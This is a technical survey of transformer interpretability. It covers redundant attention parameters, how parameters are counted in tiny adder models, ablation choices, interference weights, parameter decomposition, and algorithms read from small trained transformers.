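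Rounding can make this estimate too low. To show this, Konda chose an untrained three-layer network with 96 parameters and query and key weights close to zero. The exact rank was 52, but double-precision arithmetic with a cutoff for tiny values gave 40. The 12 missing numbers belonged to the last layer's QK matrix, which had an extremely small effect on the output. Konda leaves open how common the problem is in trained networks.

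### Replacing the query matrix with the identity

If some parameters are redundant, we might remove them. *KV-weights are all you need for skipless transformers* (Graef, 2024) shows how to do this in transformers without skip connections or normalisation. In these models, two matrices often follow each other with nothing in between, so we can multiply them in advance. The query matrix, which must be invertible, merges into the feed-forward layer before it, with a compensating change to the key and value matrices. The output matrix merges into the feed-forward layer after it. This would remove 15% of the weights from a version of the language model Mistral-7B without skip connections, but practical language models do have skip connections.

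Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, extend the idea to some models with skip connections. (They first released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026.) Their method starts from the fact that an attention layer uses its input only through the products $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$. Here $W_Q$ contains the query matrices of all heads side by side, so it is $d \times d$ when the head dimensions add up to $d$. If it is invertible, we can give the layer $XW_Q$ as its input and use

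$$I, \qquad W_Q^{-1}W_K, \qquad W_Q^{-1}W_V$$

as its query, key and value matrices. All three products stay the same. The same method can turn the key or value matrix into the identity instead. Either way, one of the layer's four $d \times d$ matrices disappears, saving 25% of the attention parameters.

The freedom within heads is not enough to turn $W_Q$ into the identity, because in a layer with 12 heads it can fix only a twelfth of the entries. The rest of the saving comes from changing the coordinates of the residual stream, which all layers share. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that any one layer's query matrix can become the identity, but removing the query matrix from every layer needs stronger assumptions. Each layer would need its own coordinates, and a skip connection around a feed-forward layer passes the stream on in the old ones. Their proof for all layers works if the skip connections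 go around attention only, or if every layer has the same weights.

All of these results also assume that the model has no normalisation, which generally does not commute with a change of coordinates. The change must also be applied to the embedding and unembedding matrices, so a model that uses one matrix for both would need two separate matrices. A model with a single head of full width, like the AlgZoo transformers, needs none of these assumptions, because one can merge $W_Q$ into $W_K$ and $W_O$ into $W_V$.

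To test whether practical models need the query matrix, Karbevski and Mijoski trained 12-layer language models from scratch on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124.4 million | 2.944 |
| Identity query matrices | 117.3 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller feed-forward layers | 117.3 million | 2.955 |
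| Standard, narrower residual stream | 117.9 million | 2.956 |
| Identity query matrices, larger feed-forward layers | 124.4 million | 2.929 |

The model without trained query matrices performed as well as the standard one and had about 7 million fewer parameters. But these models had normalisation, skip connections around both kinds of layer, and one shared matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the theorem does not explain the result. The result shows that training can find an equally good model without query weights, but it does not show that the two models compute the same function.

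The comparison also favours the reduced models somewhat. Karbevski and Mijoski tuned the learning rate for these models, settling on peaks about three times as high as the baselines', but kept the baselines at a standard setting. They list repeated runs with different random seeds as future work, so it is unclear how much of a difference of 0.011 or 0.015 is due to chance. Their conclusion that the query weights "contribute nothing to generalization" is stronger than this evidence supports.

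### Parameter counts in the AdderBoard contest

People who try to build the smallest possible transformer have to decide which numbers count as parameters. AdderBoard, the ten-digit addition contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, requires at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. In mid-April 2026, the smallest entry with hand-set weights had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62, both with 100% accuracy.

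The contest counts each distinct parameter once, however many times the model uses it. For example, the 62-parameter model reuses its key matrix as its value matrix and the transpose of its query matrix as its output matrix. The count includes learned position vectors but not fixed ones.

Other rules give very different totals for the same model. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded adder with 95 nonzero weights. It also gives totals of 36 if identity matrices are excluded, and 28 if one column of the embedding table serves two purposes. *TinyAdder*, another hand-coded model, needs only 9 parameters, but its author concedes that this is "pushing the rules". A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, is stricter about fixed values. It counts both frozen and trained parameters, and most other numbers stored in the model.

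The example task shows how much such rules can lower the count. Uniform attention is enough for the four inputs, so we can set all query and key weights to zero and use value weights of 1 and 0.5 with an output weight of 1. If we don't count zeros and ones, this head has one parameter, 0.5. This count omits the choice of where to put the zeros and ones, which is also part of solving the task.

#### MicroAdder

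In mid-April 2026, the contest leaderboard listed Arseniy Zarechnev's 67-parameter entry (under the name evindor) in second place. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a smaller trained model than the leaderboard showed, with 57 parameters, that answered all 10,010 test problems correctly. The result is self-reported in a paper Zarechnev wrote with Claude, which he describes on the project's GitHub page as a weekend project rather than a real scientific paper.

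The model has one attention head and a residual stream of width 5, with two coordinates for the digit and three for its position. Its parameters are as follows.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Ten digit embeddings, evenly spaced on an arc | 3 |
| Two learned position vectors | 6 |
| Shared query and key matrix, with a rotation angle | 13 |
| Attention output, as a product of a column and a row | 10 |
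| First feed-forward matrix | 10 |
| One matrix with three uses | 10 |
| Normalisation weights, shared by three steps | 5 |
| Total | 57 |

Queries and keys come from the same $3 \times 4$ matrix, but the model also rotates the queries by a learned angle, which adds one parameter. Without this rotation, the QK matrix would be symmetric, and any two positions would give each other the same score. The matrix with three uses computes the values, forms the second feed-forward layer, and converts the final vector into the form that the model compares with the digit embeddings.

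Another ten numbers were fixed before training and do not count towards the 57. They set the regular position vectors and two special ones. If the code stores them as frozen parameters, a rule that counts frozen parameters would include them.

The 57 parameters hold at most 52 independent numbers. Attention reads only the three position coordinates, so the QK matrix is $3 \times 3$. Its nine entries come from 13 parameters, at least four of which are redundant. The attention output is a column times a row, and we can double one and halve the other without changing the product, so at least one more parameter is redundant. Redundant parameters might still make training easier, so a version with nine QK parameters might not learn the task.

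Zarechnev compares the 57 parameters with hand-coded models of 36 to 40, and attributes the difference to having to find the solution by training. The difference is much larger when the comparison is with the 10-parameter entry. It is also hard to interpret, because entries differ in what their designers built into the architecture.

### Choosing a standard form

Before comparing the weights of two models, we should remove the differences that do not affect their outputs. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) considers this problem for language models whose weights someone may have copied and disguised, for example by reordering the heads and inserting an invertible matrix into each one.

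The simplest way to compare two models is to compare their QK and OV matrices instead of the factors. This removes the freedom within each head, but the heads may still be in a different order, so we have to match them first. If the models use different coordinates for the residual stream, it is better to compare the token tables $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ and $E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$, because changes of coordinates cancel in them. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output, a freedom that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) also lists. Subtracting the mean from each row of the QK table removes these constants, provided the model has no other position-dependent terms in its scores.

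Sometimes we need separate query and key matrices, such as when comparing what they read. A standard form makes a chosen $d_h \times d_h$ block of $W_Q$ the identity. In the example head, this divides the used query weight by 1.5, giving 1, and multiplies the used key weights by 1.5, giving 3 and −3, which are two of the four independent numbers. In larger heads, the chosen block should not be close to singular, because its inverse would have very large entries and magnify small errors.

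Another standard form uses the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix and gives each factor the square root of every singular value, so the two factors have equal size in every singular direction. Apart from signs, this form is unique if the nonzero singular values are all different. For the used weights of the example head, it gives a query weight of 2.06 and key weights of 1.46 and −1.46. We should remove unused weights first, because leaving in the unused query weight of 5 changes the key weights to 2.72 and −2.72 without changing what the head does.

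Training with weight decay favours such balanced factors, because they have the smallest sum of squares for a given product. It does not choose between rotations of them, which all have the same sum. Without weight decay, the balance between the two factors can be left over from initialisation. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes

$$W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$$

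For the example head, this is the sum of the squared query weights minus the sum of the squared key weights, or $27.25 - 8 = 19.25$. If such training had produced the head, the difference would have been 19.25 from the start, and we could learn nothing about OR from it. Real training takes finite steps, and Nguyen and Montúfar found that in a language model such quantities stayed roughly constant at first but could drift during long training.

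A standard form removes only changes that preserve the function on every input. So the two heads whose "=" tokens contribute 0.5 and −0.33 have different standard forms, although they agree on all four inputs of the task.

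## Which of the used parameters matter to the model's behaviour?

A weight on the computational path can affect the output, but its effect may be negligible on the inputs the model receives, and a large effect may make the predictions worse. Each of the example head's six used weights can change an answer, but setting the query weight, the first key weight or the second value weight to zero leaves all four answers correct. In a small language model that researchers at Anthropic trained, the strongest direct connection from one of the tokens only made predictions worse.

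### Removing weights one at a time and together

In an ablation, we replace a weight or an activation and measure what changes. The table shows the example head's output at "=" after we replace some of its weights with zero. An output above zero means the answer is 1. The inputs "0 1 =" and "1 0 =" give the same output.

| Weights set to zero | 0 0 = | 1 0 = | 1 1 = | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
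| None | −1.17 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 4 of 4 |
| $q_2$ | −1.17 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 4 of 4 |
| $k_1$ | −1.94 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 4 of 4 |
| $k_2$ | 0.27 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 3 of 4 |
| $v_1$ | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3 of 4 |
| $v_2$ | −1.33 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 4 of 4 |
| $o_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| $k_2$ and $v_2$ | −0.18 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 4 of 4 |
| $q_2$ and $v_2$ | −1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 of 4 |

The head needs $k_2$ only because $v_2$ gives "=" a value of 0.5. Zeroing $k_2$ alone makes the answer to "0 0 =" wrong. The score of "=" rises from −3 to 0, so "=" receives 91% of the attention and its value makes the output positive. Zeroing $v_2$ as well makes all four answers correct again, because "=" then contributes nothing however much attention it receives.

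Zeroing two weights together can also cause errors even when zeroing either one alone does not. Zeroing only $q_2$ is harmless because uniform attention still gets the four answers right, and so is zeroing only $v_2$. If we zero both, the values 2 and −2 cancel exactly on "1 0 =", and the head gets two answers wrong.

There are only 64 ways to keep or zero the six weights, so we can check them all. Nine of them, including the unchanged head, give the correct answer on all four inputs. Two of the nine are minimal, so zeroing any further weight causes an error. One keeps $v_1$, $v_2$ and $o_1$, and averages the three tokens equally. The other keeps $q_2$, $k_1$, $v_1$ and $o_1$, and attends mostly to 1s. So $v_2$ is essential in one version and absent from the other, and we can't determine from the four inputs which version is the better description. We can decide between them using longer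 inputs such as "1 0 0 =", which the equal average gets wrong and the other version gets right.

The number of combinations doubles with each added weight. For a model with millions of weights, researchers have to test weights one at a time, sample combinations at random, or search for the combinations that do the most damage.

### The choice of replacement value

Setting a parameter to zero tests only one replacement value, and other values can give a different result. In the example head, all four answers stay correct for any $k_2$ below about −0.61, while any value above that makes the answer to "0 0 =" wrong. Zeroing $k_2$ therefore causes an error, although changing it from the original −2 to −1 would not.

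In larger models, researchers more often ablate activations, such as the whole output of a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for them either. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, resample ablation with its value on another randomly drawn input, and optimal ablation with a constant chosen to keep the loss low.

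How much the example head appears to matter depends heavily on which of these alternatives is used. The next table shows the effect of replacing the head's whole output when the four inputs are equally likely. Choosing the optimal constant requires a loss, so the output is treated as the log-odds of the answer 1, which gives each answer a probability from which the loss can be calculated.

| Replacement for the head's output | Answer | Average accuracy |
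|---|---|---|
| Zero | always 0 | 25% |
| Mean, 1.20 | always 1 | 75% |
| Output on a random input | 1 in three cases out of four | 62.5% |
| Optimal constant, 1.10 | always 1 | 75% |

The head accounts for 75 percentage points of accuracy under zero ablation, but only 25 under mean ablation. Mean ablation removes only the part of the head's output that varies with the input, while zero ablation also removes the constant part. The constant part matters because three of the four inputs have the answer 1, so a constant positive output is right for most of them.

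The key and value of "=" are −2 and 0.5 on every input, so replacing either with its mean changes nothing. Neither activation therefore matters under mean ablation, but zeroing the key breaks the model's behaviour on "0 0 =".

Zero ablation can also disturb later layers by giving them inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found it too aggressive for this reason. A model reduced with zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well than one reduced with mean ablation. In a vision transformer, however, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between the two methods, and the performance loss depended almost entirely on which neurons were removed. A claim that a component is necessary should therefore specify the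 replacement value, and is more convincing if it holds for several values.

### Interference weights

A large weight in a trained model may serve no purpose. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some features must then share directions, so when training strengthens a connection for one feature, it also changes the connections of others. Olah, Turner and Conerly studied the resulting unwanted connections in toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for them in a transformer trained on English text and code in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

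Their model has one layer, with four attention heads and a feed-forward layer. It has a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no biases or normalisation, so the products of its matrices are exact. Turner and colleagues multiplied the matrices together to get virtual weights, each of which directly connects two readable units. Most of these units are tokens. The feed-forward layer's neurons are harder to read because each responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once.

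The result is the token tables of a one-layer model, with extra tables for the features. $E$ has $4{,}096 + 1{,}024 = 5{,}120$ rows because positions count as additional inputs here. The matrices $F_{in}$ and $F_{out}$ are the transcoder's input and output weights.

| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token to output score | $E\,W_U$ | 21.0 million |
| Token to output score, through attention | $E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$ for four heads | 83.9 million |
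| Querying token to attended token | $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ for four heads | 104.9 million |
| Token to feature | $E\,F_{in}$ | 21.0 million |
| Token to feature, through attention | $E\,W_{OV}\,F_{in}$ for four heads | 83.9 million |
| Feature to output score | $F_{out}\,W_U$ | 16.8 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

The expansion has over 100 times as many weights as the model has parameters, so training cannot set each weight independently. For example, the 16.8 million connections from one vocabulary token to the score of another come from two matrices with only 2.1 million numbers. Strengthening the connection from "IN" to "E" also strengthens the one from "IN" to any token whose column of $W_U$ points in a similar direction.

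One of the training texts contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the model correctly predicts the final "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output score is the one for "utions". That weight is on the computational path, since it raises the score of "utions" whenever "IN" is the current token. However, "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight never raises the score of a correct answer there.

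### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of every virtual weight. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions on real text, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because removing it lowers the loss.

Let $a$ be the list of amounts that a weight adds to each output score on a given input, and let $p$ be the model's output probabilities. Effectiveness is

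$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where the variance is that of the entries of $a$ if we draw tokens with probabilities $p$, and the average runs over the text. This estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. The estimate uses the Fisher information of the softmax, which describes how sensitive its probabilities are to small changes in the scores. Adding the same amount to every score gives a variance of zero, as it should.

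For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the unit the weight comes from, which for a token is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. A large weight can be ineffective when the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is small. Suppose a weight of 5 leads to a token whose probability is still only one in a million. When the source is present, the weight's effectiveness is about 0.00001. A weight of 2.5 leading to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.5, 40,000 times as much.

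Helpfulness for the same kind of weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

where $t$ is the correct next token and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise. For the connection from "IN" to "utions", $j$ is never the correct token, so the second term is always zero. The first term is negative whenever $s$ and $w$ are positive. The weight can therefore only do harm on the training text, though the harm is small because the model rarely gives "utions" much probability.

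We can also calculate both measures for the example head, again treating its output as log-odds and using the actual change in the output as $a$:

| Weight set to zero | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| $q_2$ | 0.091 | 0.261 |
| $k_2$ | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| $v_2$ | 0.0006 | −0.009 |

The query weight $q_2$ is the most helpful of the three because it makes the correct answers much more probable, although zeroing it changes no answer. The weight $v_2$ is slightly harmful, since it pushes the output for "0 0 =" towards zero. But if we first set $q_2$ to zero, the helpfulness of $v_2$ becomes 0.039, because the model needs $v_2$ when attention is a uniform average. So a weight's helpfulness can change sign when another weight changes.

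### Weight size as a guide

For the weights from "IN" to the output scores, Turner and colleagues found only a weak relationship between size and effectiveness. The sizes vary little, with the median about a third of the largest. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations.

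Large weights can also be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These connections are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of weight hardly changes the list. But we can't distinguish this case from the "utions" case by looking at the weights alone.

Effectiveness is also an imperfect filter. For a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the most effective. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six tables, those of moderate effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones. The weights were all helpful only at the top of the effectiveness range, and in each table the most effective helpful weight was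 at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Two large weights can also cancel. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Those inputs arrive both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other, so their sum is roughly constant. Evidence that the text is code comes through attention, and negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature from responding to them. Someone who read only the table of direct connections would wrongly conclude that the feature detects position.

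### Pruning the virtual weights

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on text not used for training or scoring. The unpruned model's loss was about 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
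|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every pruning level. Pruning 99% of the weights by effectiveness, which would leave roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

Even after the heaviest pruning in the table, 15% of the weights remain, or 50 million. A better measure of importance probably wouldn't reduce this number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, but most of these contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of all weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, which is more than the total number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% of the helpfulness would take 13.6% of all weights. The estimate adds up the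 effects of removing one weight at a time, which is unreliable for the same reason as in the example head.

The researchers attribute the large number of helpful weights mainly to their choice of units. The same computation can need many connections with one choice of units and few with another. If the model works with languages or parts of speech, one connection between two groups of tokens becomes thousands between individual tokens. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the four heads probably each do several jobs. Most of these doubts don't apply to the connections from token to output score, because tokens are unambiguous units. That makes "IN" to "utions" a stronger example than one involving features.

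The study's conclusions about the original parameters have two other limits. Each virtual weight is one entry in a product of matrices, so no edit to the model can remove that entry alone. Also, the loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so longer training might have removed some of the interference.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to learn better units from the model's behaviour. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach. It assumes that a network's parameters are a sum of parts, each responsible for a different mechanism, and that a given input needs only a few of them. Whether large networks are built this way is an empirical question, as the paper acknowledges. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended it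 to a whole language model with 67 million parameters.

They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c v_c^\top u_c + \Delta$$

This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions can overlap, there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and training selects the parts by their effect on the model's output.

A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has importance $g_c$, the researchers multiply it by a factor $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1:

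$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,v_c^\top u_c + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be removed completely or partly. The remainder always has importance 0. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to keep the output close to the original for all permitted factors, while using as few important parts as possible. An additional penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs, because such a part might combine several mechanisms.

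The main requirement is that removing any combination of the unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged. Testing only the removal of all of them at once would be easier, but two parts whose effects on the output cancel out would pass that test. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that their rule counts such parts as important, because removing only one of them changes the output.

Suppose each weight in the example head is a part and we require correct answers on all four inputs. Under the rule, we can call $q_2$ and $k_1$ unimportant, because all four answers stay correct if we shrink or remove either or both of them. The answers also stay correct if we zero $k_2$ and $v_2$ together, but zeroing $k_2$ alone breaks "0 0 =", so the rule keeps $k_2$.

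The rule also prevents a trivial solution. One could invent a separate part for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and call all the other parts unimportant. Removing the others would give a perfect match, but the parts would form a lookup table and explain nothing about the model. This decomposition fails the test because leaving some of the other parts in place would spoil the output.

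Testing every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random combinations and search for the most damaging ones. The earlier methods did not include this search. After training, the 24 matrices they decomposed had about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 of these were important at any one position in a text.

### Components in attention layers

The decomposition also applies to the QK matrix. If $v_c^\top u_c$ are the parts of a head's query matrix and $z_{c'}^\top y_{c'}$ those of its key matrix, then, leaving out the rotary encoding,

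$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (u_c \cdot y_{c'})\;v_c^\top z_{c'}$$

The number $u_c \cdot y_{c'}$ measures how strongly a query part and a key part interact. The second of the model's four attention layers used only 15 query parts and 48 key parts. Most of these parts had weights in several heads, so individual heads were poor units for describing what the layer does.

In the pair responsible for attention to recent tokens, the query part was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. The pair's effect extended across several heads, which seemed to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. The key part for punctuation and line breaks was important on only 16% of tokens. The query part it interacts with is almost always active, so attention to punctuation and line breaks depends mainly on whether such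 a token is present.

Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when they follow "it", "there" or "here", because two key parts that respond to these words interact strongly with it. In "she is", the query part is also active, but it has almost no effect on attention because no key matches it. The mechanism is rather crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

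Ablating combinations of parts also shows that a small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction when all the others are removed at once. Six parts were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. These six carry the information that the princess is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But when the researchers put back the worst combination of other parts they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts cannot suppress the parts that favour other words. With the stricter rule, the search kept 150 parts, and the probability was still 0.443 in the worst case.

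A similar mistake is possible when testing whether a part is necessary. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the symbol that closes "< u , v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant output parts of the second attention layer from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. But when they removed the same parts after removing everything outside the circuit they had found, the probability stayed close to 1. Anyone who tested the layer only inside the reduced circuit would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

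### Limits of the decomposition

Keeping only the important parts raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. The original model reached these losses after about 8 to 12% of its training, so the decomposition misses a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

The requirement about combinations also holds only partly. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of unimportant parts finds one that changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 320 steps, the divergence is 40.2, compared with about 67 for setting all the model's weight matrices to zero. So some parts classified as unimportant are very important in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but not a completely robust one, because a thorough enough search can combine many small, random effects of unused parts into a large change.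 They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

The parts also need interpretation. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the one text on which a given part was not important, and the parts scored about as well as transcoder features. Shi and colleagues give a general warning that a feature can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it. They add that dictionaries whose feature directions have barely moved from their random starting values can score nearly as well as trained ones on several such tests. The ablations are better evidence that the model uses a part, but they don't explain what happens when parts interact in the feed-forward layers. There, the method measures how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them.

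The method also doesn't remove interference. The parts of one layer still write to the residual stream that the parts of later layers read from, so we can multiply their weights together to get virtual weights as well. Turner and colleagues expect some of these virtual weights to be large and useless too.

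## What algorithms have been read from small trained transformers?

Researchers have recovered algorithms that small trained transformers use to find the largest number in a list, copy strings, sort integers and add numbers digit by digit. The composed matrices are almost enough to explain the simplest of these models. For models with feed-forward layers or several attention layers, researchers have relied much more on ablations and other experiments. In one case, an OV matrix suggested an algorithm that the head did not implement.

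### The largest number in a list

One researcher trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest number in their input. Each input contained two to six numbers from 0 to 63, and each number had its own token. Each model had one head, and both the residual stream and the head had 32 dimensions. The inputs had no final marker like "=", so the model gave its answer at the last number.

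On the input "35 14 47 61 38 54", the last position attends mostly to 61. A few attention maps can't show that this always happens, but a QK table covers every pair of numbers. For the two-number model, the table $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ showed no clear pattern at first, because it leaves out the position vectors. Including them gives

$$(E + p_{\text{last}})\,W_{QK}\,(E + p_j)^\top$$

where $E + p$ means the embedding table with $p$ added to every row. In this table, larger numbers get higher attention scores whichever number is in last place. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most. Together, the tables describe an algorithm with two steps: attend to the largest number, then copy it.

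The model can rank the numbers correctly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that attending to a number raises only its own logit, by the same amount for every number. On the input "5 4 4 4 4 4", the model is then right only if the attention score of 5 exceeds that of 4 by more than $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, because the attention on the five 4s adds up. The OV table has 64 rows but a rank of at most 32, so it can't be purely diagonal, and attending to one number must also change the logits of others. The last number also affects the logits through its direct path to the output. With two numbers, a program could check all 4,096 inputs, but with six there are nearly 69 billion.

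### Finding the name that occurs once

The models in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (October 2025) have a harder task. They receive a start token, three names and a marker, and must predict the name that occurs only once. The answer is A after "A B B" and B after "A B A". This is a symbolic version of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to". There are six names, which give 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all 60. The models have a residual stream of width 8 and no feed-forward layers or normalisation.

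| Model | Head dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 8 | about 50% probability for each name in the input |
| One layer, two heads | 4 | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position vectors | 4 | about 70% accuracy |
| Two layers, one head each | 8 | similar to one layer with two heads |

The single head attends about equally to the first two names and copies both, so they tie. It can't do better if its attention depends only on position. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the attention weights of the three names, and let $v$ be the amount by which full attention to a name raises its logit relative to the others. The logits then change as follows:

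| Input | Logit of A | Logit of B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B B | $w_1v$ | $(w_2+w_3)\,v$ | A |
| A B A | $(w_1+w_3)\,v$ | $w_2v$ | B |

If $v$ is positive, the correct answers require both $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$ and $w_2 > w_1 + w_3$, which is impossible. If $v$ is negative, the repeated name's score falls the most, but the scores of the four names that do not occur are not reduced, so those names rank above both names that do.

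With two heads, one can raise the logits of both names while the other lowers the logit of the repeated name. The study found roughly this division. The first head's output aligned best with the sum of the correct and incorrect names' embeddings. The second head's output aligned best with their difference, although it also pointed partly along the sum. The eigenvalues of the first head's OV matrix were all positive, as expected of a copying head.

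The study also treats large negative eigenvalues of the QK matrices as a sign of suppression. This is weaker evidence because such an eigenvalue describes the score a vector would give itself, while the only query that affects the answer comes from the marker, whose vector is the same on every input.

That fixed query also casts doubt on the study's claim that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. In a one-layer model with a fixed query, the ratio between the attention on the first and second names depends only on those two names and their positions, so it must be the same for "A B B" and "A B A".

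The reported pattern can still appear in an average over many inputs. Suppose that a head always prefers one name of each pair to the other by a factor of 100, and the third position to the first two by a factor of 10. If A is the preferred name in half of the pairs, the average attention on the three names is:

| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B B | 45% | 5% | 50% |
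| A B A | 5% | 45% | 50% |

This head uses only fixed scores, though it seems to pick out the name that differs. Averaged over both rows, it gives a quarter of its attention to each of the first two names and half to the third, which is close to the study's overall averages. The trained head may simply give some names higher scores. A table of the marker's score for each name and position would show whether it does.

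In the two-layer model, the marker's query can vary because the first layer has already added to the marker's vector. The first layer can also compare the third name with the two before it and store the result at the third name's position. Removing the first layer's output from the inputs to the second layer's queries, keys or values lowered accuracy by about 100, 27 and 93 percentage points respectively, so the second layer uses that output mainly through its queries and values. However, removing it from the queries left accuracy near zero, which is worse than guessing between the two names, so this change pushes the second layer towards wrong answers as well as depriving it of information.

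### Addition with one layer

A feed-forward layer after the attention head breaks the OV table in two. With $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ for the layer's input and output weights, the two tables are

$$E\,W_{OV}\,W_{in} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{out}\,W_U$$

The first table gives each token's effect on the input of each neuron, and the second gives each neuron's effect on the logits. The neurons apply a nonlinear function between these two steps, so multiplying the tables would not give an exact result.

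The researcher who trained the largest-number models also read the first table of a one-layer model that adds two numbers. Each number has its own token, and the sums go up to 127. The head attends about equally to both numbers, and the inputs to many neurons rise and fall periodically as the number increases. This resembles an algorithm for addition modulo a fixed number that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023, which represents numbers as rotations. That algorithm seems to explain most, but not all, of the model's performance.

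In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied models that represent each digit as a token, and found a very different algorithm. Their main model added two five-digit numbers and had one layer, with three heads and a feed-forward layer. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems. They worked from attention patterns, ablations and the loss for each digit during training, without multiplying out the weight matrices.

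The model writes the answer from left to right, so it can't start with the units as people do. To predict a middle digit, each of the three heads attends to a different pair of digits:

| Head | Pair of digits | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Third | in the same place as the answer digit | the last digit of their sum |
| Second | one place to the right | whether they make a carry, add up to 9, or neither |
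| First | two places to the right | whether they make a carry |

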